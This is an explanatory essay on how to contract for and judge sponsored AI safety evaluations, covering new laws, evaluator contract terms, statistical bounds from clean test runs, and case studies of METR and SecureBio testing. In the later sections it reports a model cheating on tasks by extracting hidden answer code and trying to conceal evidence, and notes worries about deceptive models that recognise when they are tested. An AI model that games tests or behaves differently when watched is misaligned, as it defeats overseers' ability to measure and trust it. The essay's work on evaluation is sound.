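California's Senate Bill 813, which the governor approved on September 9, 2026, creates an official label for evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for designating IVOs by the start of 2028. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that met the standards counts as relevant evidence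 but doesn't settle the case. An earlier draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which would have made a lenient certificate more valuable. A companion law, which CIO Dive reports the governor signed at the same time, sets up a state register of AI auditors.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to get independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on the market. Brundage and colleagues note that this duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified assessors, which could limit it because so few exist. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

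Congress had not enacted a comparable law by early December 2026. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. It followed a June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which proposed audits twice a year and would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct.

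| Law or proposal | Is an outside evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer, under the engrossed text |
| California SB 813 | No | Whoever wants an evaluation | The assessed company may pay |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign, if they can find an assessor | The developer | Probably the developer |
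| FRONTIER AI Act (not enacted) | Yes, every six months | The developer, from licensed IVOs, in Weil's reading | The developer, in Weil's reading |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, twice a year | The developer, from licensed IVOs, in Weil's reading | The developer, in Weil's reading |

All five leave the choice with the developer or the assessed company. Licensing can remove incompetent evaluators, but certification did not stop false reports in Gujarat.

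### Contract terms for one model release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 12 weeks and wants an evaluation that outsiders will trust. No law requires the developer to use a pooled fund, but it can copy much of the idea in a private contract. One week goes to choosing the evaluator, eight to testing, one to writing, one to the developer's comments and one to disputes over redactions. The fee is $1 million, at the low end of the estimate for AAL-2, with another $200,000 for repeating some tests.

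The last column gives the best evidence for each term. "Experiment" refers to Gujarat, which tested its rules together and on pollution audits.

| Term | What the contract says | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The board's safety committee signs the contract and receives the report. The product team does neither. | Observational studies: Australian ratings and UN reports |
| Selection | The committee lists at least three qualified evaluators, and a university draws one at random. | Experiment |
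| Payment | The developer deposits the full fee with the university before work starts. The university pays it out whatever the report concludes. | Experiment |
| Repeat tests | A second team reruns a random fifth of the tests. The first team doesn't know which ones. | Experiment |
| Other ties | Nobody on the team owns shares in the developer, and the evaluator does no other business with it. | Observational studies: rating agencies |
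| Scope | The evaluator chooses the questions and files a dated plan before testing. It can add tests later if it explains why. | Observational studies: the LSE survey and heart disease trials |
| Access | The evaluator can use the release version, a version without safeguards, and the relevant training records. It can interview staff in private. | Argument alone |
| Comments | The developer has five working days to comment in writing. The evaluator publishes the comments and its answers, except for protected information. | Argument alone |
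| Redactions | The developer may ask to remove only trade secrets, private data and information that would endanger security or the public. A referee who has read the full report decides. | Argument alone |
| Publication | The report appears on the planned release date, even if the developer cancels the release. | Observational studies, indirectly: unpublished drug trials |
| Updates | The conclusions cover only the version tested. The developer reports later changes, and the evaluator decides whether to test again at an agreed extra fee. | Argument alone |
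| Renewal | The contract lasts two years and cannot be renewed. The developer can end it early only if the referee finds a security breach or serious misconduct. | Argument alone |

The parties should agree to the terms on selection, payment and repeat tests together. If the developer agreed to the random draw but refused the repeat tests, an evaluator could still do careless work without anyone noticing. The draw also needs three evaluators capable of the job. If the committee can find only one, it should say so in the report and spend more on repeat tests.

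The referee has a lot of power under these terms, so the developer should not be the only one to choose who it is. The developer and the evaluator could each propose names and agree on one before testing begins, when neither knows what the report will contain. The referee would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a dangerous detail. Someone from a government AI institute might be suitable if the institute isn't also evaluating the model.

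Some findings are too urgent to hold for 12 weeks. If the evaluator finds in week three that the model can escape its controls and that the developer is already using it internally, the contract should let the evaluator tell the board and the relevant authorities at once. The details can stay secret until the developer has fixed the problem, but the contract should set a deadline after which the evaluator may disclose that the problem existed.

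## Judging a finished report paid for by its subject

Most people who rely on a sponsored evaluation had no say in its contract and see only the finished report. They usually cannot tell whether the sponsor influenced it, but they can work out how much such influence would matter.

### What a favorable report is worth to a reader

In a hypothetical group of 200 programs, 100 are sound and 100 are unsound. An honest but fallible evaluator reports favorably on 90 percent of the sound programs and 20 percent of the unsound ones. This produces 110 favorable reports, 90 of them on sound programs. A reader who initially gave a program a 50 percent chance of being sound can therefore raise that to 82 percent (90/110) after a favorable report.

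Now suppose that evaluators give in to their sponsors and rewrite half of all unfavorable reports as favorable. Of the 90 unfavorable reports, 10 were on sound programs and 80 on unsound ones, so the rewriting adds 5 and 40 to the favorable reports. Now 95 percent of sound programs and 60 percent of unsound ones receive favorable reports. For a reader who started at even odds, a favorable report raises the probability that the program is sound to only 95/155, or 61 percent.

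Even odds that the program is sound may be a generous starting point, because only 23 percent of the large education trials that published every result found a significantly positive effect. The last column of the table starts from a 20 percent chance instead.

| Unfavorable reports rewritten | Sound programs with a favorable report | Unsound programs with a favorable report | Chance of being sound, starting from 50% | Chance of being sound, starting from 20% |
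|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 82% | 53% |
| One in ten | 91% | 28% | 76% | 45% |
| Half | 95% | 60% | 61% | 28% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% | 20% |

Nobody knows the real rate of rewriting, but a reader can assume a low rate, then a high one, and see whether the decision changes. A school might try a cheap program for a term whether the estimate is 76 or 61 percent, while a ministry planning to spend millions would probably want a second evaluation.

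An unfavorable report remains equally strong evidence that a program is unsound. After the rewriting, 5 of the 45 remaining unfavorable reports are on sound programs. That is 11 percent, the same as before, because in this example nobody turns a favorable report into an unfavorable one. If an evaluator had reasons to be harsh, unfavorable reports would be weaker evidence too.

If sponsors instead shelve half of the unfavorable reports, every published report is honest, and a favorable one still raises the chance that the program is sound from 50 to 82 percent. But only 5 of the 45 shelved reports are on sound programs, so a reader who knows that an evaluation took place and sees no report should lower the chance to 11 percent.

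Reports are also late for reasons unrelated to their findings. If a tenth of all reports are late for such reasons, the chance that a program with a missing report is sound rises to 24 percent. If half are, it rises to 43 percent, and a missing report is very weak evidence against the program.

Readers can interpret the absence of a published report only if they know that someone commissioned an evaluation, for example from a public register. Without a register, a sponsor could commission up to three evaluations of the same program and publish only a favorable one, unedited. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, almost every sound program would get at least one favorable report, but so would 49 percent of unsound programs. The published report would then raise the probability that the program is sound from 50 percent to only 67 percent.

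### Discounting a reported effect

Developers' studies report effects that are, on average, 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies of the same program. When a company reports an effect of 0.34 SD for its own reading program, a reader might therefore divide by 1.7 and get 0.20 SD. Because 1.7 is an average, the result is a reasonable first guess rather than a correction of the individual study.

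Suppose three companies each report an effect of 0.34 SD, and the true effects are 0.34, 0.20 and 0.06. Dividing each reported effect by 1.7 gives 0.20, which matches the true average but understates the first effect and greatly overstates the third. Dividing also can't reduce a positive effect to zero, so a worthless program that reported a benefit would still appear to have some.

Better delivery may account for part of the ratio, so a school that will get the company's help should discount the reported effect less than a school that will run the program alone.

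Dividing also makes a study look more precise than it is. With 100 students, an estimate of 0.34 SD has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.73. Dividing everything by 1.7 narrows the interval to between −0.03 and 0.43, even though there is no new data.

A better method takes the size of the study into account. Suppose the true effects of similar programs average 0.06 SD, as in the large independent trials, and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10 (an invented figure). The reader can then combine the average with the study's result:

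estimate = 0.06 + weight × (0.34 − 0.06)

weight = 0.10² / (0.10² + standard error²)

With 100 students, the standard error is 0.20, the weight is 0.20 and the estimate is 0.12 SD. With 2,500 students, the standard error is 0.04, the weight is 0.86 and the estimate is 0.30 SD. Dividing by 1.7 instead gives 0.20 SD in both cases. The weighting allows only for chance, so if the company wrote a test that matched its own lessons, the reader should lower the estimate for the large study as well.

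### Why weak safety tests favor the sponsor

When a trial tests for benefits, a weak test usually hurts the sponsor, provided the sponsor publishes every result, because an insensitive measure or careless delivery of the program tends to hide the effect. When researchers are looking for harm, a weak test helps the sponsor because they find nothing.

Carelessness in running a trial can help or hurt a drug company, depending on whether its drug is compared with another drug or with a placebo. Suppose a placebo helps 30 percent of patients, a new drug 40 percent and an old drug 55 percent. The new drug should fail a noninferiority trial with a margin of 10 points, because it is 15 points worse than the old one. But if half the patients in each group skip their pills and do no better than on a placebo, the new drug will help 35 percent and the old one 42.5 percent, a gap of 7.5 points, which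 is within the margin. In a placebo trial, the same skipped pills would hurt the company by cutting its drug's lead from 10 points to 5.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this distinction in guidance quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. If a sound trial shows that one treatment is better than another, "the result speaks for itself". A noninferiority trial depends on whether the old drug had its usual effect on these patients, which the trial doesn't measure. The FDA calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". A reader of a safety report needs similar evidence that the test could have detected a danger if there was one.

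#### What zero failures can show

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times, each run is independent, and the model never misbehaves. If the true rate of misbehavior is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)^100. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5 percent of the time is the solution to:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

The answer is about 3 percent. For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied this "rule of three" to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a risk of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100.

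That calculation assumes the test always exposes the problem. If it does so only half the time, the evaluator sees misbehavior at a rate of p/2, and the bound doubles to about 6 percent.

| Clean runs | Share of misbehavior the test exposes | Highest true rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 3% |
| 100 | Half | 6% |
| 100 | One in ten | 30% |
| 1,000 | All | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | One in ten | 3% |

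A thousand runs of a poor test provide no more evidence than 100 runs of a perfect one. Apollo Research fears that tests might never expose the behavior in deceptive models that recognize when they are being tested. In that case, no number of runs would set an upper limit on how often the behavior occurs.

Repeated runs may not be independent either. Suppose the 100 runs are ten attempts at each of ten scenarios, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. The evaluator has then tested only ten scenarios, and the model could misbehave in up to 26 percent of the scenarios it might meet.

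An evaluator can estimate how much a test misses by planting known failures. If the test catches about half of a set of models that someone has trained to misbehave, 6 percent is a fairer upper bound on the failure rate than 3 percent. Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so even 6 percent could be too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a similar check in medicine. When a study reports no side effects, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

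#### A bound is not an estimate

A 3 percent bound does not mean that the model probably misbehaves 3 percent of the time. A model with 100 clean runs has a bound ten times as high as a model with 1,000, but perhaps only because it had fewer tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in drug safety, where the rule can make a side effect that never appeared in the trials look more common than it is.

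Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using whatever else is known about the risk. Suppose an earlier version of the model misbehaved in 2 percent of runs. If the new version were no better, it would have a 13 percent chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving. A clean result should therefore give little reassurance to a reader who has no reason to expect an improvement.

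The acceptable failure rate also depends on how many people use the model. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs with no failures, using a test that catches every failure. OpenAI cautions in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

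### What to look for in a report

Evaluators and governments have begun to agree on what a report should disclose. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological dangers. It covers what the evaluators tested, how they tested it and how the results affected decisions. The AAIMES Network, in which nine countries and the European Union develop methods for measuring AI, gives broader advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, including that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer.

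For a sponsored safety report, these are useful things to check:

| What to look for | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Scope | The conclusion covers dangers that nobody tested. |
| Access | The evaluator saw only the version with every safeguard switched on. |
| Time | The evaluator had a few days, or got the final version just before the deadline. |
| Effort to draw out abilities | The evaluator used default settings and made few attempts. |
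| Omitted tests | The report does not mention which important tests the evaluator left out. |
| Changes to drafts | The developer had to approve the report, and nobody explains what changed. |
| Ties | The report does not cover payment, free model use or other business. |

Short deadlines are common. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper treats access to the model, information about it and time separately, because an evaluator may have plenty of one and little of another. Limits on any of them can cause an evaluator to miss a dangerous ability.

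Drawing out a model's abilities takes experimentation, such as rewording instructions, allowing more time for reasoning or adding tools. Too little effort makes a model look less capable than it is. The AAIMES Network's *Best Practice* advises evaluators to record each change and its effect, and to tune these choices on different questions from those used for the final score. Tuning on the final questions can make a model look more capable than it is.

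A reader should also trace each conclusion back to its evidence. METR tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. METR got about 11 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust.

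METR based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research partly on scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies on the sponsor's own data, as METR acknowledged.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehavior, which included attempts to conceal evidence. METR accepted the implication that a cleaner record from a later model would be less reassuring. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points to a complicating result from Apollo Research, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than the previous model did. The model may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without mentioning it.

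### Applying the checks to GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17, 2026, and published a summary two weeks afterward.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers only biological misuse, so a good result would not be evidence that the model poses no other dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks.

SecureBio had access to several versions of the same underlying model. Some had all the safeguards of the public product, one had its biological filters switched off, and a "railfree" version also lacked the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous biological requests. This access led to the most important finding. In one test, the model had to get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The versions with full safeguards refused every request, but an early version with the filters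 off refused only 2.1 percent. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions.

If SecureBio had tested only the public configuration, it would have seen a perfect record and missed this weakness. The filters are not a complete defense, because users may find ways around them and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

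Even if the test had consisted of 100 independent requests, a perfect score would not rule out the updated version complying with up to 3 percent of similar requests. Requests for help with the same task are probably not fully independent, so the real upper limit would be higher.

SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, so it had 15 working days, much better than the one week it had with GPT-5.5 in April. But the updated versions didn't arrive until November 6, which left SecureBio a week to check the repair.

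SecureBio appears to have made a substantial effort to draw out the model's abilities. It used the railfree version, gave the model complex tasks as well as exam questions, and had virologists question it by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods. The model scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology, while human experts scored about 22 percent. A reader can put considerable trust in that result, since weak testing would have lowered the score. However, the summary doesn't mention access to the model's internal workings, which might have revealed more.

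The summary's list of methods does not include a systematic attempt to trick the safeguards. SecureBio was more explicit in its report on GPT-5.5, saying it had not tested this systematically and did not know whether a determined user could succeed. A model's refusal of direct requests does not prove that trickery would fail.

SecureBio's general rules let developers see reports before publication and identify confidential business information, but don't let them remove unfavorable findings. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It promises to disclose in every public report whether the company covered its costs, so readers can look for that statement. Even without a fee, SecureBio needs OpenAI's permission to test the next model early.

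SecureBio published the failure in GPT-6.2 Astra, which is some evidence of independence, though OpenAI had already fixed the problem. SecureBio's earlier *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is better evidence. It showed that the model refused only 66 percent of high-risk biology requests after its limited release, while the best models refused more than 90 percent. OpenAI still gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra a few months later.
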